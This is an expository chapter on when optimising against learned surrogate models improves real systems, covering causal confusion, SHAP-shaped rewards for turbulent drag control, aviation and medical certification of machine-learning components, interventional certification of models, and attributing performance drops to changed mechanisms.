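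## When does optimising against a learned model improve the real system?

Engineers often search for a good design or control using a *surrogate*, a learned model that replaces an experiment or a slow simulation. A computer can try millions of designs on the surrogate in the time a wind tunnel needs to test one. The engineer then builds the design that scored best, and building it is an intervention. As Vinuesa and colleagues write, "improving a design requires knowing which intervention causes what effect". A surrogate fitted to ordinary records instead predicts the outcome that usually accompanies a set of measurements.

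### The beam as an optimisation problem

Suppose an engineer wants the beam to bend as far as possible, and her surrogate model predicts the bend as (X1 + X2)/2, where X1 is the load and X2 is the gauge reading.

| Design | Predicted bending | True average bending |
|---|---|---|
| Load 0, gauge forced to 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Load 10, gauge held at 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Load 10, gauge left alone | 10 | 10 |

The surrogate gives the first two designs the same score, although one is useless and the other is excellent. Costs can make this worse. If a unit of load costs ten times as much as a unit of gauge reading, a budget that buys a load of 10 also buys a reading of 100, for which the surrogate predicts a bend of 50. A search for the best predicted value will then spend the whole budget on the gauge. This is a realistic danger because readings are often cheaper to change than the things they measure.

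A search also finds errors that have nothing to do with causes. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and the surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. On average, the design with the highest prediction will look about 2.5 units better than it is. With 1,000 designs the figure is about 3.2, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the effect, because it averages the errors over ordinary designs and the search selects an unusual one.

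### Leaving the data and acting on a non-cause

A surrogate can fail because the search leaves the range of the data. Suppose a support under the beam stops it from bending by more than 8. The causal predictor, which uses only the load, predicts a bend of 10 for a load of 10, but the beam stops at 8. Although the load does cause bending, the surrogate is wrong because nobody recorded what happens under such heavy loads.

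Optimisation can also fail because the search changes a variable that does not cause the outcome, even well within the range of the recorded data. When the load is 0, about 8 per cent of the recorded gauge readings are 2 or higher. At that load and a reading of 2, the surrogate predicts a bend of 1, which is the correct average for the recorded cases. But if the engineer forces the gauge to 2 with the load still at 0, the average bend is 0.

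More data of the same kind will not help with either problem. In the original setting, a beam would reach the support less than once in 100 million rows, and the weight on the gauge would stay at 1/2 however many rows the engineer collected. She needs rows with heavy loads, which would reveal the support, and rows in which somebody has set the gauge, which would show that it has no effect.

Even then, ordinary training on the old and new rows together only partly corrects the model. If 5 per cent of the rows come from an experiment that sets the gauge at random with its usual variance, the gauge's weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. If half of them do, the weight is still 0.18. Fitting the experimental rows alone gives the correct weights, 1 for the load and 0 for the gauge.

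In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data directly. They trained an image classifier on photographs in which every car had a small mark in one corner. The classifier came to rely on the mark, and adding it to pictures of other things changed 33.5 per cent of the predictions. They then continued the training with a few extra images. In one version, half of these were correctly labelled pictures of other things with the mark added. The other version used the same pictures without the mark.

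| Extra images | Fall in changed predictions, with marked counterexamples | Fall, with the same images unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

The unmarked images helped a little, but 200 helped no more than ten. The counterexamples helped more as their number grew, because each one broke the link between the mark and the label. But the researchers had to know that the mark was the problem before they could make the counterexamples.

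### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to penalise designs that differ greatly from the recorded ones. A simple version gives each design the score

score = prediction − (k/2) × (distance from the data)²

where k is the strength of the penalty and the distance is in standard deviations. The table shows the result when the engineer searches over loads with the causal predictor, and when she keeps the load at 0 and searches over gauge readings with the two-input predictor. For the gauge, the distance is measured from the usual readings at a load of 0.

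| Penalty strength k | Load chosen | Predicted bend | True bend | Reading chosen | Predicted bend | True bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

For the load, a strong enough penalty makes the prediction reliable, but a penalty of 1 is needlessly cautious and gives up most of the bending the beam could safely provide. The engineer cannot tell from her records that 1/5 is better than 1 or 1/10. For the gauge, the penalty makes the false prediction smaller but never corrects it.

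*Conservative objective models*, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, are surrogates trained to give low scores to designs that a search would otherwise exploit. The method starts from recorded designs and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction raises the prediction, as an optimiser would. Training then lowers the predictions for the resulting designs and raises them for the recorded ones, while still fitting the data. But a load of 0 with a reading of 2 is an ordinary recorded case, so this training should not lower its prediction. Such methods deal with designs outside the range of the data, but an engineer still has to find out which inputs are causes.

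### Choosing what to change

When real experiments are possible but expensive, engineers often use *Bayesian optimisation*. This method fits a surrogate model that estimates its own uncertainty, uses the surrogate to choose the next experiment, and refits it to the result. Each round includes a real intervention, so a single trial of forcing the gauge would show that it has no effect. With dozens of inputs, though, such trials can use up the budget.

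Aglietti, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, use a causal graph to decide which variables are worth setting. Their simplest test has three variables, where X affects Z and Z affects Y, and the aim is to make Y as small as possible:

Z = e^(−X) + noise
Y = cos Z − e^(−Z/20) + noise

An ordinary search for the best pair of X and Z values is wasteful, because the graph shows that X has no effect once Z is set. Setting Z also achieves a lower average of Y than setting X can. Setting Z to about −3.2 brings the average of Y down to −2.17. Setting X can never bring the average of Z below zero, since e^(−X) is always positive. If the noise has variance 1, the lowest average of Y that can be reached through X is about −1.46.

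The method depends on how accurate the graph is. If the graph wrongly shows the gauge as a cause of bending, the engineer wastes some experiments and then discovers the mistake. A missing arrow from a real cause is worse, because she may never try changing that variable.

### Correcting an imitator

A controller can also learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for several moments, so the light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking a moment later. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians in the road. When the network drives the car, nobody is pressing the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for them.

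Like the gauge, the light is an effect of the quantity that the network predicts. Removing it from the inputs would make the network less accurate on held-out recordings but better at driving. De Haan and colleagues cite a real comparison of this kind. A network that received the recent history of the drive predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far.

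Their remedy uses a small number of interventions:

1. Train one network to work with any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random subset during training and indicating which inputs are hidden.
2. Let the network drive with different subsets and record how well it does. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.
3. Favour the subsets that do well, and repeat.

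When the network drives, its own actions determine whether the light comes on, so the correlation in the recordings no longer holds. A subset of the inputs that includes the pedestrian but not the light will then do best. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, and a test setting where a few bad drives do no harm.

### Controlling turbulence with SHAP

Vinuesa and colleagues support their argument about optimisation with a study of drag, the friction between a moving fluid and a wall. In *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023), controllers were trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error in pursuit of a reward, which in this case was lower drag. They reduced drag by 30 per cent in a simulated channel, about 10 percentage points more than a standard method. *Improving turbulence control through explainable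 deep learning* (Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues, 2025) examines whether another reward would work better.

Their controllers blow or suck fluid through the wall of a simulated channel. Each one receives two velocities at the point directly above it, and all of them use the same neural network. The total flow through the wall is always zero. The researchers trained the controllers in a small channel and tested them in one with about nine times the wall area, using four rewards:

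- **Drag:** less friction at the wall.
- **Bursts:** fewer of the motions that carry fast fluid towards the wall and slow fluid away from it.
- **Streaks:** weaker streaks of fast and slow fluid along the wall.
- **SHAP:** lower attribution scores across the flow.

The SHAP reward needed two further networks. The first learned to predict the flow a short time ahead, and the researchers calculated a score for how much the velocity at each grid point contributed to its prediction error. The second learned to estimate these scores directly from the flow, which was over 200 times faster than calculating them. A controller earned more reward when the total size of the estimated scores fell.

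The table gives the percentage reduction in drag, averaged over 150 starting states. *Opposition control*, the standard method, blows or sucks against the vertical motion above the wall. The friction Reynolds number is higher when a flow has a wider range of eddy sizes. A boundary layer is the flow over an open plate, and it thickens downstream. Net saving is the reduction in drag minus the power the controllers use.

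| Reward | Channel, Reynolds number 180 | Net saving there | Channel, Reynolds number 550 | Boundary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 33.7 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 32 |
| Drag | 31.9 | 25.9 | 22.5 | 8 |
| Bursts | 26.9 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 8 |
| Streaks | 20.9 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 0 |
| None (opposition control) | 22.9 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 15 |

The learned controllers were all trained at a Reynolds number of 180, so the last two columns show how they performed in flows they were not trained on. The SHAP controller did best in both. It beat the drag controller by only 1 point in the faster channel, but by about 24 points in the boundary layer, where the other learned controllers did worse than opposition control. In the original channel it also used about half as much power as the drag controller, which tended to switch between full blowing and full suction.

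These are real effects of interventions on a simulated flow, and the simulation calculated the drag independently of the SHAP scores. This matters because the SHAP reward is itself a surrogate. The network that estimated the scores was trained on uncontrolled flow, and the researchers did not retrain it as the controllers changed the flow. A controller could have exploited the network by producing a flow with low estimated scores but high drag, but the drag fell.

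### Why did the SHAP reward work?

Vinuesa and colleagues conclude that reducing the mechanisms responsible for drag "tackles the root rather than the symptom". The abstract of a related talk, *Causally-Relevant Structures in Turbulence Revealed by Explainable Deep Learning*, describes the high-scoring regions as causally relevant because they affect a model's ability to predict the flow, but a region can be important to that prediction without affecting drag.

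A simpler explanation for the drag results is that the search using the drag reward stopped short of the best controller. The simulation calculates drag directly, so a controller that reduces drag by more also earns more of that reward. A perfect search would therefore have found a controller at least as good as the SHAP one. But even in the small training channel, the SHAP controller reduced drag by 37.4 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent for the controller trained on the drag reward.

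Beneitez and colleagues give much the same explanation. They describe the SHAP values as "sophisticated reward shaping", a substitute reward that makes good behaviour easier to find when the controllers observe only part of the flow. They illustrate this with an agent on a small two-dimensional map with many local peaks. They trained 60 agents with each reward, and those trained with the SHAP reward did better on average, even when scored by the original reward.

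A substitute reward can also make performance worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot, then trained it further with 1 subtracted from the reward at every step. Its performance on the original task fell by 30 to 42 per cent, although the training showed no sign of a problem. The robot normally earns 1 per step for staying upright, so the subtraction probably removed its incentive not to fall.

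There is also little evidence about how much of the SHAP advantage came from luck in training. The choice of starting states can't explain the 1.8-point difference in the large channel, but the researchers trained several controllers with each reward and tested only the best, so another round of training might have reversed a difference this small. The gap in the boundary layer is much harder to attribute to luck. It might reflect better information about turbulence, or just the SHAP controller's smoother change from suction to blowing, which could make it less sensitive to new conditions. Training many controllers with each reward, and with a reward for smoother response, would help to separate these explanations.

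A follow-up casts more doubt on the idea of a root cause. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Reveals Energy-Efficient Control Strategies for Turbulent Drag Reduction*, Tonti and Vinuesa (2026) note that SHAP scores for predicting velocity identify different structures from those for predicting friction. They conclude that the earlier reward did not, in general, target the structures most responsible for drag, so they compared it with rewards based on predictions of friction and of pressure at the wall, using 50 starting states at a Reynolds number of 180.

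| Reward | Drag reduction (%) | Power used (%) | Net saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | 31.9 | 5.9 | 26.1 |
| SHAP for velocity | 33.2 | 3.0 | 30.2 |
| SHAP for friction | 34.1 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| SHAP for friction and pressure | 34.4 | 0.4 | 34.0 |
| None (opposition control) | 23.1 | 0.2 | 22.9 |

The power figures are percentages of the uncontrolled drag. Adding pressure hardly changed the drag reduction but cut the power by a factor of more than six. The controllers acted mostly where the wall pressure was close to zero, so they had little pressure to work against. They also changed their action more slowly, on a timescale closer to the lifetime of the eddies near the wall.

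It is unclear why this reward had that effect. Tonti and Vinuesa made it by averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks, one that scores friction and one that scores pressure. Averaging often works for networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, but networks trained separately may represent the flow in incompatible ways, so the averaged network may not give valid scores for friction or pressure. Tonti and Vinuesa also chose the proportions that gave the best results, although every mixture they tried had a net saving of at least 32.1 per cent. They have not yet tested the new reward at higher Reynolds numbers or in a boundary layer.

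All these results come from simulations at Reynolds numbers far below those of an aircraft in flight. Beneitez and colleagues also note that their calculation underestimates the power real actuators would need.

### Loops that choose their own experiments

Vinuesa and colleagues propose AI agents that study a learned model of many flows and decide which conditions to explore next. The model then influences which data it will learn from. This can make many experiments unnecessary, but if the model wrongly gives a region a low score, the agents may never collect the data that would correct the error.

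Zhang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search a simulated five-dimensional design space where the best design was known. The search began with 32 observations and added ten in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 332. Region A was broad and easy to find, with an average value of about 0.67. Region B was narrow and remote, with an average of about 0.73 and the highest peak in the space. In 19 of 20 runs, the program ended up ranking A above B and had found nowhere better than A. The other run found a third region, and the researchers left it out. They designed the space to be difficult, so 19 out of 20 does not indicate how often real searches fail.

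Every observation in these runs came from intervening on variables that affected the outcome, but this was not enough because the program did not intervene in the right place. In a similar simulation, the surrogate's error on a fixed set of other designs fell for about 15 rounds and then levelled off, even in a run where the surrogate was wrong about the best design. An engineer watching that error could have thought that the search had succeeded.

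For each run, the researchers also constructed a second world with the same 332 observations, but in which A was truly better than B. The surrogate's ranking was therefore correct in one world and wrong in the other. Analysing the observations could not show which world the program was in; only a further experiment could, as with the two beam systems with their arrows reversed.

Zhang and colleagues then added a few accurate observations to each run and refitted the surrogate.

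| Observations added | Rankings corrected, random locations | Rankings corrected, locations near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Random locations fail because a narrow region occupies very little of a five-dimensional space. A region that covers a fifth of the range in each dimension fills 0.2⁵ of the space, or about 0.03 per cent, so the chance that any of ten random observations lands in it is roughly 0.3 per cent. In the second world, where A was better, none of the additions reversed the correct ranking.

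The observations near B corrected the ranking but did not correspondingly reduce the surrogate's error over the whole space. A loop that chose experiments only to reduce that error might therefore never make those observations. The researchers could make them because they already knew where B was. In a real search, someone would need another reason to look there, such as a physical theory or an earlier experiment that the surrogate cannot explain.

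## Can a model's behaviour under intervention be certified before use?

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer tests each component on the ground and then flies the whole aircraft, and an authority examines the results. The manufacturer has to state the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, show that it behaves acceptably throughout them, and keep records that others can audit. Showing acceptable behaviour is harder with learned components because nobody wrote down the relationships they use. Good results on recorded data show that these relationships held in the past, but not that they will hold after a sensor fails or a procedure changes.

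### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the main European document, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The guidance introduces *learning assurance*, the planned work to establish with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust. Developers must also define an *operational design domain* (the range of conditions the component must handle) and record in-service data for monitoring and accident investigation.

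EASA will at first keep learned components out of the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade airborne equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA rules out levels A and B for components trained on labelled examples, and allows components trained without labels only at level D.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the operator will detect changes in the data, and what the authority needs to be able to audit. The effort should match the risk. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, so an engineer who uses a surrogate to pick a wing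 shape and then tests the wing in full might not have to qualify the surrogate.

Much of this is still provisional. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on the 2024 guidance. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

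Industry is writing its own standard through SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a "process standard", meaning that it covers how developers build a component and get it approved. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives a target of June 2027 for a companion report on reinforcement learning, the method behind the turbulence controllers.

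In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates learned software used as a medical device. Its December 2024 guidance lets a manufacturer get advance approval for certain later changes, such as retraining. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds recommendations on validating performance in relevant patient groups and monitoring it after sale.

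### Where interventions come in

One reason EASA's 2024 guidance gives for making models explainable is to establish "causal relationships between the input and the output of the model". This concerns interventions on the model's input, which cannot show whether the gauge in the beam example affects the bending. Robustness tests that alter the input have the same limit.

Neither the definition of learning assurance nor EASA's 2026 summary of its framework mentions interventions on the system that the model describes. But a test of abnormal conditions can involve such an intervention. If the declared conditions include a failed gauge, somebody has to disconnect the gauge or simulate its failure, and the two-input predictor will do badly. This failure will be tested only if the people who wrote the list of conditions thought to include it. A randomised trial of a medical device is also an intervention,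 but it changes whether doctors use the device. It can show that patients do better with the device without showing which relationships inside the device would still hold if hospital practice changed.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most demanding requirement: showing that the evidence covers the whole operational design domain, with no critical gaps. The size of the domain alone makes this difficult, since ten operating conditions with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations.

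Complete coverage of the inputs would still not be enough. An ordinary gauge reading and a forced one can have the same value even though the beam bends by different amounts on average. A domain defined only by input values cannot separate the two cases. The domain also has to specify how those values arise, for example by requiring a working gauge that nobody has tampered with.

Engineers have some freedom in how they define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a new procedure to an airborne collision avoidance system and obtains a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use. Two applicants could therefore both claim complete coverage despite having tested different things.

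### Using explanations as evidence

Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They propose a framework with three pillars but do not test it. All three pillars depend on methods for validating explanations, which they list among the research still to be done. The beam and some of the earlier experiments give an idea of how each pillar might perform.

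**Checking explanations against physics.** An expert can expose a bad model by comparing its explanation with conservation laws, known scaling relations or other established knowledge. No physicist would accept the formulas that symbolic regression extracted from the orbit-predicting transformer of Vafa and colleagues. An engineer who sees a high attribution score for the gauge will know that the gauge does not cause the beam to bend. She still has to decide whether this matters, because using the gauge is appropriate if the model only estimates the current bend. An explanation that agrees with physics is weaker evidence about a model than one that conflicts with it. The short-memory network of Liu and colleagues contained an almost perfect representation of gravitational force, but it could not respond correctly to a star of a different mass.

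In one kind of stress test, an engineer runs the model under unusual or extreme conditions and measures how stable its explanations are. Vinuesa and colleagues expect this to reveal failures long before they appear in ordinary performance scores. Good evidence supports stress tests that measure accuracy. For example, testing on pixelated photographs revealed differences between 50 classifiers that had seemed equal. The evidence for measuring explanations instead is thinner, and in the beam example the method can miss the fault. When somebody sets the gauge at random with its old variance, the two-input predictor's error rises from 0.5 to 2. The usual SHAP scores for the two inputs are half the load and half the reading, so the typical size of each score does not change. The correlation between the scores falls from 0.58 to 0, but an engineer could see the same fall in the raw inputs.

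The engineer treats disagreement between attribution scores as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. This should work for underspecification, where training can return many equally accurate models. If a clerk copies the load into a second column, one training run may give most of the credit to the original and another to the copy. This disagreement correctly indicates that the data cannot separate the two columns. But every run on enough of the original beam data gives the load and the gauge equal weights, so the explanations agree even though all the models fail when somebody forces the gauge to a different reading.

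Explanations can therefore help an engineer decide what to test, especially where the physics is well understood, but the engineer must still run the test.

### The observational floor

In the September 2026 preprint *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues ask whether running a limited number of interventions can guarantee a model's behaviour under the rest. They first prove that recorded data alone cannot guarantee it.

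Suppose a learned alarm reads two sensors. The sensors agree in every record, and the alarm sounds when both are high and stays silent when both are low. Four rules fit these records. The table shows what each rule predicts if both sensors are high and an engineer forces one low.

| Rule | Sensor 1 forced low | Sensor 2 forced low |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds only if both are high | Silent | Silent |
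| Sounds if either is high | Sounds | Sounds |
| Follows sensor 1 | Silent | Sounds |
| Follows sensor 2 | Sounds | Silent |

The first two rules disagree about both interventions, so any prediction an analyst makes for either one is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Her error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100 per cent, and at least one must be 50 per cent or more, which is no better than tossing a coin. More records would not help her, because the records are identical under both rules.

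Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the general version. If error means the share of allowed interventions that a model predicts wrongly, then for any method that learns only from records,

worst-case expected error ≥ 1/2 × (largest disagreement between two models that fit the records)

This *observational floor* also has a version for continuous quantities. In the two beam systems, whose arrows point in opposite directions, forcing the gauge to 3 gives an average bend of 0 in one and 2 in the other, so any single prediction of the average is off by at least 1 in one of them.

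More records help when a combination is rare. If the sensors disagreed once in a thousand cases, a large enough dataset would determine the rule. The limit that more records cannot remove comes from combinations that never occur under the conditions in which people collect the data, so held-out data do not contain them either.

### Certifying by experiment

Their procedure, *interventional separation selection*, works as follows:

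1. Take every candidate model that fits the records.
2. Decide which interventions are allowed, give each a cost, and set a limit on the cost. The cost measures how far the intervention moves the system from the state in which the engineer found it.
3. Run the cheapest allowed intervention on which two of the remaining models disagree.
4. Discard the models that predicted the result wrongly.
5. Repeat until no allowed intervention within the limit separates any two of the remaining models.

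If the true system was among the candidates, every remaining model now predicts it correctly under every allowed intervention within the limit. This is because no result can eliminate the true model, so it remains, and all the remaining models agree.

Suppose the engineer forces sensor 1 low and the alarm keeps sounding. Only the second and fourth rules remain. If she then forces sensor 2 low and the alarm still sounds, only the second rule is left. If sensor 2 had been sealed so that she could not interfere with it, she would have stopped after one test with two rules remaining. Both rules make the same prediction for the only intervention allowed, so she could issue a certificate without knowing which is right.

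This suits an audit because an outside examiner can check the stopping condition using only the surviving models, without knowing the truth. The allowed interventions and the cost limit also form a declared range of operation, which specifies what someone does to the system rather than listing input values.

The check has to cover every candidate, because any model left out might be the true one. Ten sensors that always agree leave 1,022 combinations of readings unseen, and since the alarm might sound or stay silent in each, there are 2^1022 candidate rules. Khanzadeh and colleagues avoid listing them by writing the test results as constraints and using an optimisation program to search for a disagreement. In general this search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but it becomes manageable if each intervention can change only a few variables.

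Inspection records can reduce the number of experiments needed. A candidate model may fit an observation only if a chance event occurred, for instance if a momentary fault in a part set off the alarm. If an inspector has confirmed that the part was working normally, the engineer can discard that candidate without running an intervention.

### Networks that read colour instead of shape

The main experiment uses images of three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is below five and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is five or more. In the recorded images, large digits are close to red and small digits close to green, so a rule based on colour gives every image the same label as the intended rule based on shape.

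Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of these pictures, and the networks made no errors on held-out images. When they edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time. The colour rule differs from those labels equally often, so the networks had learned colour. When one in ten training digits had a random colour, the networks' rate fell to 3 per cent with enough images.

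They then audited 18 other networks, each on ten images. The auditor knew the general form of these networks but not how much each one relied on shape or colour. He had 3,000 ordinary images to learn from, and could also recolour a digit or swap it for a digit of the other size. The penalty for recolouring was the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty for a swap was 1. The certificates had to predict the network's output probability to within 0.05.

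For the 15 networks whose structure matched the candidates, certification with a cost limit of 0.5 took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. These interventions had a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 when the auditor chose interventions at random and used the same stopping rule. The true network was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images. For those images, the researchers checked the certificates from 1,728 runs against every allowed intervention and found them all correct. For the other 4 per cent of images, 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong.

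Swapping a shape counts as 1 towards the limit, so the certificates with a limit of 0.5 cover changes of colour but not of shape. Each certificate also applies to only one image, so an auditor who wanted to cover a whole operational domain would have to repeat the work for many images or find a way to generalise between them.

The certificates also describe how the network behaves, not whether its answers are correct. A network that uses only colour can receive a valid certificate because the auditor has learned to predict its behaviour, so someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. The same procedure could in principle use a real machine as the true system, but real interventions are slower and noisier than editing an image, and they make it harder to be sure that nothing else changed. Khanzadeh and colleagues extend the guarantee to noisy systems, where it holds with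 a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

### When the certificate is void

The guarantee fails if the true system is not among the candidates, and the procedure may not reveal this. Suppose the alarm actually follows a third, backup sensor that has always agreed with the other two. Forcing either of the first two sensors low leaves the alarm sounding, so the engineer concludes that it sounds if either is high. Under all four candidate rules, the alarm is silent when both are low, as in the records. The procedure therefore never tests that case, and the engineer does not find out that the alarm would keep sounding if both were forced low.

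In every candidate model of three audited networks, the internal unit representing the pointer determined which digit was selected. The networks actually selected the digit through a separate path, so changing the unit had no effect. Certificates based only on image edits were still correct at a limit of 0.5. But when the limit was 1 and the allowed interventions included setting the unit directly, 97 per cent of runs ended with a void certificate.

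The remedy is a separate validation phase, in which the auditor runs random allowed interventions, including ones on which all the candidates agree. Twenty of these exposed 69 per cent of the void certificates, leaving nearly a third undetected. An auditor who chose every intervention at random discovered the problem in 97 per cent of runs, but at a limit of 0.5 this cost about 20 times as much as the targeted procedure. The number of validation tests needed is about

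ln(1/β) / ρ

where ρ is the share of allowed interventions that the certificate gets wrong and β is the acceptable chance of missing the fault. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, an auditor needs about 60 tests if the certificate is wrong for 5 per cent of interventions, and about 3,000 if it is wrong for 0.1 per cent. Rare faults are the ones that matter most in aviation, so random validation would be expensive there. Passing it also does not prove that the true system was among the candidates.

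The networks in this study were also favourable cases in other ways. Each had a single unit for each digit, so it was clear where to look for what the network had perceived. In a large network, the auditor would first have to find a combination of activations that holds this information. The colours also had to lie on a finite grid, and the worst-case computing time grows exponentially. The study shows that behaviour under intervention can be certified for small systems of known form, and that this can take little computation, but it is still far from certifying an aircraft.

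### Does a retrained model measure the same thing?

Developers often retrain a model after certification, on newer data or for another site, which is why the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. A retrained model can be as accurate as the old one and still give different outputs for the same input. This matters a great deal when people treat the output as a measurement.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) calls a learned measurement *stable* if different legitimate versions of the training process give readings that agree on the same observations, wherever the quantity being measured is unchanged. Legitimate versions include new training runs, new samples of data and updated software, but not changes to the goal, such as measuring surface temperature instead of air temperature. Readings still agree if they differ only by an allowed change of scale, such as from Celsius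 to Fahrenheit.

She gives the example of two thermometers that rely on learned models. To add numbers to her example, suppose one reads 0.5 degrees too high at 40 degrees and 0.5 too low at 0, with the error changing steadily in between, and the other has the opposite errors. Both are off by 0.25 degrees on average over this range, so they would score equally on a test of accuracy. But if a laboratory replaces the second with the first on a 40-degree day, its records will show a one-degree jump that never happened. Physicists would treat this pattern as a failure of measurement rather than as noise, because the disagreement depends on the quantity being measured.

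The usual tests do not rule out systematic differences between models of similar accuracy. Tests of generalisation and calibration compare one model's outputs with the correct labels, and two models can do equally well while making different errors. Robustness tests vary a single model's inputs or conditions, whereas tests of measurement stability compare different models' measurements of the same quantity. Žliobaitė supports this distinction with a case study of temperature measurement, in which models with comparable accuracy differed systematically.

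She also separates measurement stability from stability under intervention. A model can have either without the other, so certification would need to test for both. Predictors retrained on enough of the original beam data give almost identical predictions, yet all fail if somebody forces the gauge's reading. Conversely, two thermometers could both respond only to temperature, under any intervention, and still give different readings.

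Comparing versions takes relatively little work because it does not require the correct answers. An engineer can run the old and new models on the same observations from the whole operational domain, check whether the difference between them changes with the reading, and repeat the interventions from the earlier audit. In the procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues, the old certificate carries over if answers are exact, the new model is among the original candidates, and it matches the old model on the records and on each of those interventions. Retraining could produce a model outside the original candidates without anyone noticing, for instance by creating a new path around an internal unit, so the engineer would also have to repeat the random validation tests.

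## How can a failure be traced to its cause?

After an aircraft accident, investigators work backwards through the records to find the steps that led to it. Vinuesa and colleagues want people to be able to audit learned models in a similar way, partly because someone has to pay when a failure causes serious damage.

An investigator may want to know why a model's average performance fell between two settings, for example after a move to a new hospital, or why it failed on one occasion, such as a missed diagnosis. The answers can differ, because a faulty gauge may explain most of a rise in average error without having caused a particular bad prediction.

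To explain a fall in average performance, an investigator has to work out how the model would perform if only one thing had changed. This requires describing the system as separate mechanisms that can be changed one at a time. Comparing variables is not enough, because a change in one variable spreads to everything it affects. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a service whose users become more or less active. If the service has attracted more young people and each age group behaves as before, only the mix of ages has changed.

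To explain a single failure, an investigator has to ask what would have happened on that occasion if something had been different. The answer to this counterfactual question depends on the noise on that occasion as well as on the mechanisms.

### Sharing out a fall in performance

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, propose a way to divide a change between mechanisms:

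1. Draw the causal graph and estimate each variable's mechanism in the old setting and in the new one.
2. Starting from the old mechanisms, replace them with the new ones one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average the results.

The averaging is necessary because the effect of one replacement can depend on which others came before it. The method uses the same Shapley rule as SHAP, but divides a change among mechanisms rather than a prediction among inputs.

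Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the rule to a model's performance. There are usually no data from a world in which only one mechanism changed, so they reweight cases from the old setting:

weight of a case = product of (new probability / old probability) over the replaced mechanisms

Each probability is for a variable's value given its direct causes. Cases that would be more common under the new mechanisms therefore count for more. This works only if the old data include every kind of case that occurs in the new setting.

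### The calculation on the beam

Suppose an engineer uses the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 at a new site. The loads there have variance 4 instead of 1, and someone has unplugged the gauge, so X2 is unrelated noise with variance 3.

| Loads | Gauge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Working | 0.5 |
| More variable | Working | 0.5 |
| As before | Unplugged | 2 |
| More variable | Unplugged | 2.75 |

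The error has risen by 2.25. If the engineer changes the loads first, they add nothing, and unplugging the gauge then adds 2.25. If she unplugs the gauge first, this adds 1.5, and the loads then add 0.75. The averages are

share of the loads = (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375
share of the gauge = (2.25 + 1.5)/2 = 1.875

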